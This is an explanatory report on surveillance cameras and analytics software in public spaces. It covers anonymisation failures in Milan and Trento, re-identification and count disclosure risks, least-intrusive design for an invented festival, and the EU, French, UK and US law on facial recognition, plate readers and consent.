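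The company replied that nobody could track people between its cameras, and that it had to leave body shapes visible because it used them to train the software. With only two cameras, the risk of someone tracking people's routes was fairly theoretical, but every clip showed people's clothes and locations. The authority held that the training requirements had no bearing on whether the footage was anonymous. It fined the company €9,000, mainly for misleading notices and for failing to prove that it had assessed the risks before starting.

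Re-identification software is designed to do this matching. La Quadrature du Net, a French campaign group, gives an example in its briefing to members of parliament, *Note sur l’article 9 de la proposition de loi*, which quotes an official report on how police looked for a man who had committed a violent assault on a scooter. The footage was too poor to identify him by sight, but it showed a two-coloured T-shirt with an unusual design. For days afterwards, investigators obtained the city's video and ran it through software that searches for people of similar appearance. Nearly ten days after the assault, the software found someone in an identical T-shirt, and the police then identified and arrested the attacker.

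The official report describes this as a success, and it surely was one for the victim. But police ran hundreds of hours of footage of other people's movements through the software to find one T-shirt. The software used a numerical code for the wearer's appearance to single him out before anyone knew his name, so a promise that a system "does not identify anyone" means little if the system stores such codes.

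### Trento's cameras and microphones

Weak anonymisation did little to protect two research projects run by the northern Italian city of Trento, MARVEL and PROTECTOR. On 11 January 2024, after an investigation prompted by press reports, Italy's data protection authority ruled that both projects had processed personal data unlawfully. According to Rappler, Trento was the first Italian local administration to be penalised over data from AI tools.

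MARVEL combined video from Trento's existing security cameras with sound from street microphones, and software analysed both for events that might endanger the public. *Italy*, an account by the civil liberties group Statewatch, puts the project's EU funding at almost €6 million, of which Trento received €210,000. The city installed six listening devices in February 2023.

PROTECTOR, a project to protect places of worship, combined camera footage with hateful messages and comments from social media, including Twitter and YouTube, and analysed them for negative emotions and signs of a threat. Partners tested the technology in Antwerp, Sofia and Trento, with €1.8 million from an EU security fund. The legal scholar Caso (2024) reports in *Verso una città smart e dispotica?* that the project shared data with the Antwerp police and Bulgaria's interior ministry.

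Trento said that it anonymised the MARVEL data immediately after collection. The authority found that people could still be identified from their build, clothing, surroundings and routes, and it cites this reasoning in its Milan decision. Sound recordings raise a further problem because people say names, addresses and illnesses aloud in the street. Trento's notices did not make clear that the projects might use recorded conversations.

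Besides the faulty anonymisation, the authority found no adequate legal basis for the projects, noting that scientific research is not part of a city council's official role. The data could reveal crimes and religious beliefs, information that has special protection. The city had also passed data to outside partners and had not carried out an impact assessment, although the authority considered the processing massive and invasive.

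The authority fined Trento €50,000, or half that if the city paid within 30 days. It also banned further use of the data and ordered the city to delete it. Caso explains that the fine was modest because the authority accepted that the city had acted in good faith. The authority did not penalize a third project, PRECRISIS, because it had not yet processed any data.

Later that month the city said it was considering an appeal. The mayor told La Repubblica that if Trento didn't build such tools itself, it would fall behind and have to use tools that others might design with less care. In November 2025, almost two years after the ruling, councillors Giulia Bortolotti and Alessia Tarter submitted a written question, Comune di Trento's *Attuazione del provvedimento del Garante per la protezione dei dati personali* (2025), asking whether the city had deleted the recordings, what it had reported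 to the authority and how it would check future projects.

The mayor's argument might justify research, but it does not meet the purpose test. Caso describes the aim of the data processing as training the software, so no officer in Trento needed the output to make a decision. Without the recordings, people on the street would have been just as safe that day, and the developers would have had to train on something else, such as staged scenes with paid actors.

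### When a count reveals a person

Numbers can identify people too. Suppose the invented festival publishes the number of entries at each gate for every minute. A woman has told her employer that she is ill, but a colleague notices her near Gate 4 at about nine. The figures for that gate show one entry at 09:07 and no others between 09:00 and 09:15. The colleague can now be fairly sure that she went in at 09:07, even though the figures contain no names. If the exit figures show one person leaving at 09:31 and nobody else before ten, he can also infer that she stayed for 24 minutes.

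| Published entries at Gate 4 | Figure | What the colleague can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 09:07 to 09:08 | 1 | She went in at 09:07 |
| 09:00 to 09:15 | 1 | She went in during that quarter of an hour |
| 09:00 to 10:00 | 46 | She may have been one of the 46, or may have walked past |
| 09:00 to 09:15, with a minimum count of 10 | "Fewer than 10" | Possibly nobody went in |

A 15-minute interval is too short at this gate, although it might be long enough at the main entrance. The city should therefore choose an interval that suits its quietest gate, or hide every count below a minimum. If it replaces hidden counts with "fewer than 10", that label has to include zero, or readers could infer from it that somebody had been there.

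Readers can sometimes work out a withheld figure by subtraction. If the city publishes a total of 212 entries across four gates and lists 96, 71 and 44 for Gates 1 to 3, anyone can calculate that Gate 4 had one. Withholding a second gate's figure or rounding the total to the nearest 50 prevents this. Overlapping periods create the same problem. If the city reports 46 entries from 09:00 to 10:00 and 45 from 09:15 to 10:00, readers can tell that there was one entry between 09:00 and 09:15.

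Even the density readings in the counts-only version of the festival have this weakness. Early in the morning, a count of 1 that moves from zone to zone traces one person walking down the street. Sending a colour instead of a count, as on the Seoul street displays, removes the trace because an empty zone and a zone with one person are both green.

### The method for the festival

Gate counters would be a good start at a fenced concert, but people can enter the festival street from side roads and front doors, and a total for the whole site would not show a supervisor which zone is filling up. Stewards are necessary in any case, but from the ground they see only the people nearest to them. Depth sensors would work where the city can hang them directly overhead, under an arch or a footbridge, but not along most of an open street. Event cameras could miss a crowd that has stopped moving. Low-resolution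 video would require either someone to watch 40 feeds or software to count people.

The least intrusive method that serves the aim is to estimate crowd density on the device and send out only one colour per zone, while keeping the stewards. Some estimates will be wrong, so a steward should still be able to raise an alarm when the display is green. The city may not need all 40 cameras. It could put them only where crowds build up and have few ways out, and use depth sensors wherever there is a structure to hang them from.

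The devices should have no storage for images and should send their readings over a radio link too slow to carry video. This would give visitors the kind of material protection that Reiman preferred to rules. The city could check the software without recording visitors, unlike the Milan company, which recorded passers-by. It could film volunteers standing at known densities before the festival, and compare the software's readings with stewards' counts on the day.

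This choice would leave investigators without footage of an accident. They would have the sequence of colours, the radio log and witnesses, which may not be enough to explain why somebody was hurt. If the city wants footage to investigate accidents, that is a second purpose, with a different decision-maker and a much longer timescale, and the city should ask the same four questions about it separately.

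## Checking what the law allows

The least intrusive method can still be unlawful if the city has no legal basis for using it, which was one of Trento's failings. A city should therefore answer five legal questions about its proposal before it buys equipment.

1. Does a law give this body the power to use this software in this place for this purpose?
2. Does the software process biometric data, meaning data from technical processing of bodily or behavioural traits that allows or confirms a person's unique identification?
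3. If it identifies people, does it do so live as they pass, or later from a recording?
4. Who operates it: the police, another public body or a company?
5. Before starting, does the city have to write an impact assessment, or get permission from a judge, a regulator or some other outside authority?

### European Union

In practice, the fourth question has to be answered first, because the answer determines which data protection law applies. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers an events department, a transport agency or a company that counts pedestrians for the city. When police process data to prevent or prosecute crime, the Law Enforcement Directive applies instead. The same camera can fall under both laws. At the hypothetical festival, the GDPR covers a density warning for the crowd supervisor, while the directive covers an officer's search of the same camera's footage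 for a pickpocket. If the police share the control room, the city must decide in advance who is responsible for each use.

Both laws require a legal basis. For a public body, this is usually a task that EU or national law gives it, and the processing must be necessary for that task. Consent rarely works as a basis on an open street. A general duty to keep public events safe may be enough for counting people, but it is much less likely to be enough for tracking individuals, because European courts expect the law to be more precise for more intrusive measures.

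Ordinary video of a face is personal data, and it becomes biometric data when software turns the face into a template that can single out the person. The GDPR then forbids processing it unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. The realistic exception for a city is a law that serves a substantial public interest and contains safeguards. Police may process biometric data to identify someone only when strictly necessary and, in most cases, only when a law authorises it.

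Re-identification is harder to classify. A numerical code made from someone's gait or build probably counts as biometric data if it can single them out, but one made only from their T-shirt probably does not. The T-shirt code is still personal data, and it can be used to pick someone out in much the same way, as the French assault investigation showed.

The GDPR requires an impact assessment before any large-scale, systematic monitoring of a publicly accessible area, whether or not the data are biometric. The city has to describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and what it will do about them. If a high risk remains, the city must consult the data protection authority before starting. The EU's Law Enforcement Directive has similar rules for the police.

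The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, adds rules about the systems themselves. Since 2 February 2025 it has banned live remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement. "Remote" means that the system compares people with a database without their taking part, usually from a distance. "Live" includes short delays, so police cannot escape the ban by running the match a minute later, although the Act does not say how long a short delay is. There are three exceptions:

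- searching for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- finding or identifying somebody suspected of a listed serious crime, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, if the maximum sentence is at least four years.

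Police can rely on an exception only if their own country has passed a law that allows it. They must also assess the effects on fundamental rights, and a judge or independent authority must approve each use in advance.

Suppose a child goes missing at the invented festival. In an urgent case, the police may switch the system on before asking for approval, but they must ask within 24 hours. If approval is refused, they must stop at once and delete the data and the results. They cannot add shoplifters to the list while they look for the child. In a country without the necessary law, they cannot switch the system on at all.

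The ban covers only law enforcement. An organiser who wanted to use live face matching to keep out troublemakers would have to comply with the GDPR instead, which in practice means finding a specific law that allows the matching or getting each visitor's explicit consent.

Police have more freedom to match faces in a recording. When they use face matching to search for a particular suspect or convicted person, the Act requires them to seek approval from a judge or an administrative authority within 48 hours. They do not need approval for the first identification of a possible suspect from facts directly linked to the offence, such as a still image of somebody throwing a bottle. This exemption is wide, because investigators will often want the software to identify an unknown person. The Act forbids untargeted searches with no link to an offence, the threat of an offence or a missing person.

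The Act classes live and later identification as high-risk, along with emotion recognition and any sorting of people by protected traits that it does not ban. Software that only counts people is not on the high-risk list. The vendor of a high-risk system must manage its risks, test its accuracy, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. The city or police force using it must follow the vendor's instructions, assign trained staff to oversee it, keep the logs for at least six months and assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use. Two trained people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, unless EU or national law treats this as disproportionate for police work.

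The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments made that year moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses described here. The approval rule for later identification is in the same part of the Act, so its date moved too. A public authority that already has a system in service by the new date has until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless the system's design changes significantly. For now, the main limits on searching recorded faces come from data protection law and national criminal procedure.

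### France's lengthening experiment

France passed a statute specifically for software on public cameras, so its experience helps show how well a specific legal power limits a programme. Article 10 of the law of 19 May 2023 on the Paris Olympics allowed algorithmic video surveillance as an experiment, solely to detect, in real time, signs of terrorism or serious danger to people at large-scale sports, recreational and cultural events. A decree listed eight things the software could flag, including fires, abandoned objects, people lying on the ground and overly dense crowds. The prefect, who represents central government in each département, had to authorise each use.

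An amendment published by the Assemblée nationale, France's lower house of parliament, restates the safeguards of the 2023 law. The software may not use biometric identification, biometric data or facial recognition, and it may not automatically link its results to other personal data. It may only alert someone to a listed event, and an alert alone cannot justify a prosecution or a decision about a person.

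The Conseil constitutionnel, the court that reviews French statutes, upheld the article in May 2023 with the single reservation that a prefect must end an authorisation as soon as the reasons for it no longer hold.

Parliament has since moved the end date twice. The Conseil d'État, which advises the government on bills and is France's highest administrative court, recounts most of the history in its *Avis sur un projet de loi renforçant la sécurité du quotidien* (2026).

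| Date | Step | End of the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 19 May 2023 | Olympic law | 31 March 2025 |
| 24 April 2025 | Conseil constitutionnel strikes an extension out of a transport bill because it had nothing to do with the bill | 31 March 2025 |
| 5 February 2026 | Parliament adopts a law for the 2030 Winter Olympics | 31 December 2027 |
| 21 July 2026 | Parliament adopts the RIPOST law | 31 December 2030 |

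RIPOST is named after the initials of the Assemblée nationale's *Projet de loi visant à offrir des réponses immédiates aux phénomènes troublant* (2026), a wide-ranging bill on public order. The Conseil d'État gave its opinion on the 2030 date six weeks after Parliament agreed to the 2027 date, before the second trial period could have produced any results.

Article 50 of the RIPOST law keeps the original purpose and leaves the ban on facial recognition alone, but it widens the list of places. The adopted text, which the Sénat published with this provision numbered as article 19, now covers any event that is particularly exposed because of its size or circumstances. It also adds buildings and places open to the public that face such risks, with the interior minister deciding which ones. The length of an authorisation depends on the place:

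- For an event, it lasts up to one month and the prefect can renew it.
- For a site at risk because of exceptional circumstances, it lasts as long as those circumstances probably will, up to three months, and the prefect can renew it.
- For a permanently exposed site, it lasts as long as the permit for the cameras themselves, which can be five years.

The prefect must suspend an authorisation once its conditions no longer hold, so the reservation from 2023 is now in the text.

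La Quadrature du Net, which campaigns against the technology, accuses the government of preventing a real public debate by advancing in small steps. Its *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) reports that authorisations can now last three months and be renewed indefinitely, so surveillance could become almost permanent. The three-month limit applies only to exceptional circumstances, and the law is looser at permanently exposed sites than the group reports, which makes its conclusion more plausible. But the group goes beyond the text when it describes the software as a hunt for "suspicious" people, since the law permits alerts only for predetermined events.

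Their claim that officials interpret serious risk broadly is better supported. Prefects had already decided that Taylor Swift concerts, a music awards ceremony and Paris Saint-Germain football matches posed such a risk. In September 2026 the minister's list of sites was still unknown.

The Conseil d'État found no constitutional obstacle to the extension. It reasoned that the 2030 Olympics justified the new date, that a longer trial would allow a better evaluation, and that the scope was still limited to particularly grave risks. It also endorsed a demand from the CNIL, France's data protection authority, that the minister justify each site individually rather than just name a general category. But the same opinion opens with a broader warning about security measures that governments first justify by exceptional circumstances and later extend in stages or make permanent. The history of article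 10 seems to fit that warning, although the Conseil d'État did not apply it to the article.

The Conseil constitutionnel upheld most of the law on 14 August 2026, according to RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026). Its decision (2026-915 DC) removed several provisions, including a rule that would have let police officers generally work under pseudonyms. Boursorama's *Tous les policiers et gendarmes sous pseudonyme?* (2026) explains that the judges found the scope of that rule too vague. The decision left Article 50 in place. An amendment recorded by the Assemblée nationale would have barred the software from political and trade union gatherings, but the adopted article does not.

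Article 50 does not cover searches of stored footage, which fall under a separate power in French law. According to a report by the Assemblée nationale, investigators in a criminal case may run analysis software on existing recordings in response to a judicial request, under the CNIL's supervision. A French city could therefore accurately promise residents "no searches, only real-time alerts" from its own programme, but it could not promise that investigators would never search the recordings.

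The RIPOST law also changed the rules for plate readers. Previously, police could keep a sighting that matched no wanted vehicle for only 15 days, and nobody could consult it even then. Under the bill, as the Conseil d'État describes it, police can keep every sighting for a year. Authorised officers can consult all of them for the first month, but after that they need a magistrate's permission and an investigation into a listed offence. The Conseil d'État considered this proportionate because inquiries into organised crime can take many months. However, the change also lets officers search records of drivers with no link to any crime, which they could not do before. According to La Quadrature du Net, the final law also lets intelligence services analyse vehicle movements with algorithms.

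Many French supermarkets use software that looks for the gestures of shoplifters, although La Quadrature du Net reports that both the Conseil d'État and the CNIL have found it illegal. The Assemblée nationale voted to allow a trial, but a joint committee of the two houses removed the clause. The software is still widely used without a law authorizing it, so a vendor's many existing customers are not evidence that its product is legal.

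### United Kingdom

British police began using live facial recognition without a statute written for it. They relied on their general common-law powers and on data protection, human rights and equality law. The leading case on whether that was enough is *Bridges v South Wales Police*, which the Court of Appeal decided in August 2020.

Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, had twice been near the force's cameras in Cardiff, once on a shopping street before Christmas 2017 and once at a protest outside an arms fair in 2018. The system compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of several hundred people and deleted the templates of those who did not match almost immediately. The court accepted that it had still processed the biometric data of everybody it scanned. It found the force's use unlawful for three reasons:

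- The rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras.
- The force's impact assessment wrongly assumed that the rules were adequate, so it did not properly address the risks to people's rights.
- The force had never satisfied itself that the software was free of racial or sex bias. The vendor kept its training data secret for commercial reasons, and the court said that this did not excuse the force from its own equality duty.

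Bridges lost on proportionality. The court thought the effect on him was negligible, and that a negligible effect does not become serious just because many other people experience it too. This reasoning addresses an objection about the effect on one man in Cardiff, but it does much less to address the objections about linked records and unchecked power, which concern what the police can do with the system as a whole.

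The judgment therefore allows live facial recognition but requires police forces to write down who may go on a list and where they may use the cameras, and to test the software for bias. A city in England or Wales that wants face matching at a festival should ask to see all three in writing. "People of interest to the police" would be too vague a category for the list.

Ordinary cameras come under the Surveillance Camera Code of Practice, which the government issues under a 2012 statute. The code applies to England and Wales and has 12 principles. These include specifying a purpose, reviewing the system regularly, publishing a contact point and keeping footage no longer than the purpose requires. Police forces and local councils must have regard to the code. Breaching it is not an offence, but a court can take the breach into account. In *Bridges*, the judges treated the code as part of the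 legal framework but found it too general to settle whom police could look for with facial recognition and where they could use it.

The Home Office consulted from December 2025 to February 2026 on a new legal framework for facial recognition and similar technologies, including software that infers people's emotions or actions. A city should check what legislation has followed before it relies on the older rules.

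In January 2026, the High Court heard a separate challenge to the policy of London's Metropolitan Police. The claimants were Shaun Thompson, a youth worker whom officers stopped after the software wrongly matched him with a wanted man, and Silkie Carlo, who runs the campaign group Big Brother Watch. They argued that the policy still leaves officers too free to choose where to use the cameras. The High Court must follow *Bridges*, so the requirements about watchlists and locations do not depend on who wins.

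### United States

The United States has no general federal law on data protection or facial recognition. The main national limit is the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. It restricts looking at camera data only if doing so counts as a "search", in which case police usually need a warrant, which a judge issues on evidence of probable cause. Most of the litigation is therefore about when observation becomes a search.

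In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court limited the 1983 rule that drivers' movements on public roads are not private. The government had obtained 127 days of location records from a robbery suspect's phone company without a warrant. The court held, by five votes to four, that this was a search because such records let the government reconstruct almost anyone's past movements cheaply and in detail. The majority said it was not questioning conventional tools such as security cameras, leaving lower courts to decide when a camera network is no longer conventional.

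The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied *Carpenter* to cameras in *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021). A contractor's planes had photographed about 90 per cent of Baltimore once a second in daylight, and the police could go back through 45 days of images. Although each person appeared only as a dot, the court ruled by eight votes to seven that consulting this record was a search, because officers could identify people by following a dot to a home or workplace or by linking it to a camera on the ground. The ruling suggests that low resolution alone is not a reliable safeguard.

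#### How many plate readers are too many?

Plate readers fall between security cameras and surveillance planes in how much they record. In *Schmidt v Norfolk* (2026), drivers in Norfolk, Virginia, argued that the city's network of plate readers breached the Fourth Amendment. On 27 January, Judge Mark Davis ruled for the city. According to Bloomberg Law's *Court Finds Norfolk's License Plate Cameras Are Constitutional* (2026), he thought that plate readers might "someday" violate the Constitution but did not yet do so in Norfolk. The case differed from Baltimore's because the planes there recorded nearly everything outdoors, whereas Norfolk's readers recorded a car only when it passed one of them and so did not capture all of a driver's movements.

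The plaintiffs appealed to the Fourth Circuit, which decided the Baltimore case. The Policing Project, a group that works on police accountability, urged the judges in its *Amicus Brief in Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026) to treat use of the network as a search. The ACLU's *Schmidt v. Norfolk* (2026) describes another brief, which stresses that the plate readers feed interconnected databases and record people who are not suspected of a crime. EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, argued that police can combine plate data with other records to infer drivers' identities.

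The judge's test is awkward for a city because the result can change while the law stays the same. A network that passes today may fail after the council buys another hundred readers or joins a database that includes its neighbours' readers. Nobody has said how many sightings are too many. A lawyer who tells a council that plate readers are constitutional should also state the network size, storage period and sharing arrangements the advice is based on.

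Judges reached opposite conclusions in two criminal cases in autumn 2026. In Oklahoma, a deputy had searched a database for a car, apparently only because it had a California number plate, and received a month of data with more than 50 sightings in several states. Judge Sara Hill excluded the evidence in October and called the practice "indiscriminate mass surveillance". In November, Judge Bill Lewis refused to follow her in an Alabama case against a defendant accused of taking a minor across state lines for sex, as Sanders (2026) reports in *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*. He relied on the older rule about movements on public roads.

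Tokson (2026), in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, argues that recent federal and state cases point towards plate readers being unconstitutional, but the challenges still face long odds, according to Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras still* (2026). The Oklahoma ruling does not bind judges in other districts, as the Alabama case showed, so appeals court decisions will matter more. Besides the Norfolk appeal, a federal appeals court in Chicago has taken up a challenge to Illinois's plate readers (Bilyk, 2026, *Chicago appeals court to weigh in on fate of IL license plate*).

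A 2026 Supreme Court decision on geofence requests may help the challengers. In these requests, police ask a technology company which phones were in a given area at a given time, so the search covers bystanders as well as suspects. Mealey's *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case* (2026) reports that the Court ruled that a geofence case involved a search and sent it back to the Fourth Circuit. Geofence requests often cover only an hour or two, so short-term location surveillance may also count as a search. It is still uncertain whether the ruling extends to cameras, because a car on the road is less private than a phone company's records.

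#### State statutes

State laws give more definite answers than the Fourth Amendment does, at least in the states that have them.

| State | Technology | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire | Plate readers | Police must delete a sighting within three minutes unless it produces a match that they act on |
| Virginia | Plate readers | Deletion after 21 days in most cases; use only for listed purposes, such as criminal investigations and missing people |
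| California | Plate readers | Agencies must publish a usage policy and may not share data with agencies outside the state |
| Washington | Facial recognition | Live identification and persistent tracking need a warrant or court order, except in emergencies |
| Montana | Facial recognition | State and local government may not use continuous facial surveillance |

The three-minute and 21-day storage periods reflect different purposes for plate readers. Three minutes is enough to check a passing car against a list of stolen vehicles. Storing data for weeks makes sense only if police want to look up later where a car has been, and that use is close to the location tracking in *Carpenter*.

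Well-known laws can also have surprising gaps. Illinois's biometric privacy statute has cost technology companies large sums, but it exempts state and local government. California's plate reader law sets no general storage limit for cities, so San José could keep its data for a year. The civil liberties groups that sued San José rely on the state constitution, which can protect privacy more strongly than the federal one. Elsewhere, a local surveillance ordinance may be the only law that names the technology.

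### The festival in each system

The three versions of the invented festival raise different legal problems in different places. The table covers cases where the city uses the cameras for one day and no local ordinance applies.

| Version | EU | England and Wales | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density colours only | Needs a public task in law and probably an impact assessment; outside the AI Act's high-risk list | Data protection law and the camera code apply | Probably not a search |
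| Stored video | The same, with a justified storage period; police access depends on national procedure | The same, with a justified storage period | Probably not a search at one site for one day |
| Live face matching by police | Banned outside the three exceptions, and then only with a national law and outside approval | Possible with clear limits on the list and locations, an impact assessment and a check for bias | Unsettled under the Fourth Amendment; depends on the state |

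In France, the first version would probably have to meet more requirements than the table suggests. Excessive crowd density is on the official list of events, so article 50 would cover real-time warnings from the city's public cameras, and the city would need the prefect's authorisation. Under the adopted text, alerts also have to go to "competent security services". Hired stewards may not qualify, in which case the municipal police or the fire service would have to receive the warnings and pass on instructions.

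The law therefore does not always set the strictest requirements for the most intrusive uses. A French city may need a prefect's approval to detect overcrowding in a street, while a city in an American state with no facial recognition statute might match every visitor's face without approval from anyone outside the police department. Officials in the American city still have to answer the ethical objections, without a statute to cite in their defense.

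## Consent, notice and the right to object

Under European law, walking into a street full of cameras is not enough to count as valid consent to them. The law requires much more, and cameras over an open street meet almost none of the requirements. A city could still try to answer both the legal and ethical objections by arguing that attendance at its festival is voluntary, so people who come have agreed to the cameras.

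### What valid consent requires

The GDPR defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous sign of a person's wishes, made through a statement or a clear affirmative act. Consent must also be as easy to withdraw as to give. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, explains each condition in its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020). All of these conditions are hard to meet in a public square that thousands of people cross every day.

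Before a person can consent, she has to know who wants her data and why. If she comes around a corner looking at her phone, she is on camera before she could have read a notice. She must also be able to refuse without much hardship. If a monitored square lies between her home and the station, refusing means taking a detour twice a day for as long as the cameras stay up.

Consent covers only the purpose a person agreed to, so agreeing to crowd counting would not let the police search the same footage for a suspect. The person must also do something that clearly signals agreement. Walking past a sign does not qualify, because they may only be crossing the square. According to Ecovis in *European Data Protection Board adopts guidelines on consent under the GDPR*, the EDPB accepts that waving at a smart camera can signal agreement if the person knows what the wave means. That might work for one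 person at a kiosk, but in a square the software would have to analyse everyone to find out who had waved.

Withdrawal is harder still, because the system must identify a person before it can leave them out of its analysis, perhaps by matching their face against a list of people who have refused. Honouring a refusal this way would take more surveillance than ignoring it. A device that sends out only counts cannot leave out someone who objects, because it does not identify the people it counts.

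The same problem arises when only some people have agreed to face matching. The EDPB's *Video devices & data protection* (2026) describes a hotel whose cameras alert the manager when a VIP arrives. The VIPs have agreed, but the software has to analyse every guest's face to find them, so the hotel needs every guest's consent.

A ticketed event differs in that the organiser can tell people about the cameras before they pay. But the clause about cameras is usually part of terms the buyer cannot negotiate, and the EDPB presumes that consent bundled in this way is not free. If one person buys four tickets for a group, the other three have also agreed to nothing. Consent could work for a separate entry lane where visitors who enrolled beforehand get in by face matching, while everyone else shows a ticket at the next gate. It would not cover cameras over the crowd inside.

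Some people on the route have even less choice. A child goes where her parents take her, and a resident of the invented festival street has to use it to get home. The EDPB doubts that employees can freely consent to camera monitoring by their employer, because they may fear the consequences of refusing. It makes an exception for a film crew filming in an office, if the employer offers anyone who objects an equivalent desk elsewhere. The events department could similarly move a steward to a street without cameras on the same pay, but it has little to offer a stallholder whose pitch is under a camera.

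### The legal task that replaces consent

Under the GDPR, consent to a public authority is unlikely to be freely given, because people depend on the authority and usually have no alternative. Free consent is still possible. In one of the EDPB's examples, residents can validly consent to a municipality's email updates about roadworks, because those who decline can find the same information on its website. People who pass a street camera have no comparable way to decline.

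European public bodies therefore normally rely on a task set by law instead of consent. Métropole Nice Côte d'Azur's *La régulation du trafic routier par vidéoprotection* (2026), a public notice about road cameras, cites a public-interest task, gives a storage period of 10 days, and lists traffic management, people's safety and fire protection as purposes. The EDPB considers "property protection" too vague a purpose and suggests "preventing theft in the warehouse" instead. By that standard, people's safety is also too vague.

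A valid reason to install a camera does not automatically justify using software to analyse its images. Nice wanted to run intrusion alerts on its cameras at school entrances, but the French regulator, the CNIL, concluded in May 2025 that existing law did not permit this. The city went to court, and the Conseil d'État ruled against it on 30 January 2026. *Municipality of Nice* (2026) held that the law allowing security cameras in public places does not authorise systematic automatic analysis of their images.

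A city that relies on a legal task does not need to ask permission, but it must show that the processing is necessary for the task, tell people about it, answer requests for their data and delete what it no longer needs. People can also object on grounds relating to their own situation. The city must then stop processing their data unless it can show compelling reasons that outweigh their interests. A woman hiding from a violent former partner would have a strong case against a camera that records her street. The Law Enforcement Directive does not include this right, so she could not use it against police work under that directive.

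### The French position on augmented cameras

In July 2022, after consulting on a draft, the CNIL published a position on how the right to object applies to "augmented" cameras, its term for cameras with software that automatically analyses their images. The position covers public spaces but not facial recognition. According to *CNIL's position on "smart" cameras in public spaces*, an English summary, the CNIL feared widespread surveillance of the population and recommended using these cameras as little as possible.

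The CNIL restated its reasoning in *Synthèse des références juridiques applicables* (2024):

1. The GDPR guarantees the right to object "at any time", so people must be able to use it in practice.
2. Augmented cameras capture everyone who passes. In most cases they cannot skip people who have already objected, and the operator cannot interrupt the analysis for them.
3. In other cases, objections would defeat the purpose. An intruder, for instance, could object to intrusion detection.
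4. An operator that cannot offer a workable way to object therefore needs a legal text that sets the right aside, justifies doing so and provides safeguards.

A government regulation is enough to authorise the software for many uses, but only parliament can authorise police uses that could affect basic freedoms, as it did for the Olympics.

The CNIL treats statistics more leniently. An operator can exclude the right to object without a new legal text if the software produces only anonymous totals, the operator keeps no images, and the processing is not meant to lead to an immediate decision. The operator must also be carrying out a public-interest task, or show that objections would seriously hinder the statistics. People may still base later decisions on the totals.

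| Use | How the CNIL treats it |
|---|---|
| Showing passengers which metro trains are least full | Statistics, if the results are anonymous |
| Sending staff to a place that has become too crowded | Operational |
| Closing a platform or concert hall at a set number of people | Operational |
| Showing a sports advertisement when somebody runs past | Operational |
| Detecting dumped rubbish on a town's security cameras, to respond at once or start proceedings | Forbidden without a specific law |

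RATP, which runs the Paris metro, had argued against the draft in *Observations relatives à la consultation publique de la CNIL sur les caméras* (2022). During a trial, RATP could offer another route to passengers who wanted to avoid the test area, but it said this would be hard to manage across a network. It also considered waiting for a specific legal text for every new use unrealistic, and found it paradoxical that shopping centres could use AI for much more intrusive purposes than a public transport operator.

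RATP's best argument was about the delay the draft required between filming people and using the totals. The draft gave a week as an example for shopping centres. RATP planned to film departing trains through their windows, count the passengers and show people at the next station which carriages had room. This information would reach different people from those counted, but only minutes later, and a week's delay would have made it useless.

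In its final position, the CNIL accepted displays of this kind, and ActuIA reports that operators could already use them without specific supervision. But the CNIL did not extend this treatment to systems that prompt staff to act immediately. RATP had argued that its measures would not affect the passengers it had counted. That argument would not help a festival, because its stewards act to protect the same people the software has counted.

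The position still stands, but the CNIL now accepts that a local authority can pass its own formal act to set aside the right to object within its legal responsibilities, except for police purposes. CNIL (2025) confirmed the test for statistics after working with RATP on time-of-flight sensors, which measure distances with light and generally do not show recognisable faces. Its staff concluded the sensor images are not anonymous where security cameras cover the same space, because someone could compare the two. In July 2025, the CNIL also opposed cameras that estimate customers' ages in shops, partly because customers would have to accept facial analysis to buy age-restricted goods, according to Lewis Silkin's *Surveillance or safeguard* (2025).

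At the invented festival, the density warning prompts a steward to act within a minute, so the CNIL would class it as operational even though the device sends only a colour. In France, the city would have to use the experimental regime that began with the Olympics, and that regime's 2023 decree excludes the right to object. The exclusion is reasonable for crowd safety, because a person who opts out of the count still takes up space. If the software left out one visitor in ten, a device set to warn at four people per square metre would not do so until the actual density reached about 4.4. A resident who objects to stored video has a better case, since removing her from a recording does not put the crowd at risk.

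### Whether a vote can stand in for consent

If individuals cannot refuse monitoring, perhaps their elected representatives can consent for them. The French rule on local acts already lets a local authority set aside an individual right under certain conditions. Councils also decide on street lighting and one-way systems without asking every resident, and it would be unfair to let one person veto a measure that protects everyone else in a crowded street. A council that debates a programme in public and can reject it has a better claim to decide than an events department acting alone.

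The vote gives the programme democratic authority, but a resident who objects and is outvoted has still not consented. That authority is also weaker when the people being monitored cannot vote. If 30,000 of the 50,000 festival visitors live elsewhere, the council answers to a minority of the people under the cameras. Children and many migrants cannot vote either. In Long Beach, California, non-citizens make up more than 12 per cent of the population, according to *Trust, transparency and technology* (Shaffer, 2025).

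A rule meant to protect a minority can fail. A 2018 ordinance barred Long Beach agencies from giving information to federal immigration officials, but the city's police shared plate-reader data with them over ten months in 2020. The city says this was inadvertent. One resident told Shaffer that saving half a second at a car park exit could not be weighed against a neighbour's deportation.

A council should therefore approve only terms that people who would have refused could tolerate. The festival monitoring that recorded only counts comes close, because it leaves no images for another agency to request. Councillors can use surveys and workshops to hear from people who have no vote before making a decision.

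### Notice as a design task

Notice is useful even when people cannot refuse. Shaffer draws on Daniel Susser, who considers online consent an illusion but thinks disclosures help people make informed choices. Someone who knows about a camera can take another street or complain to a councillor.

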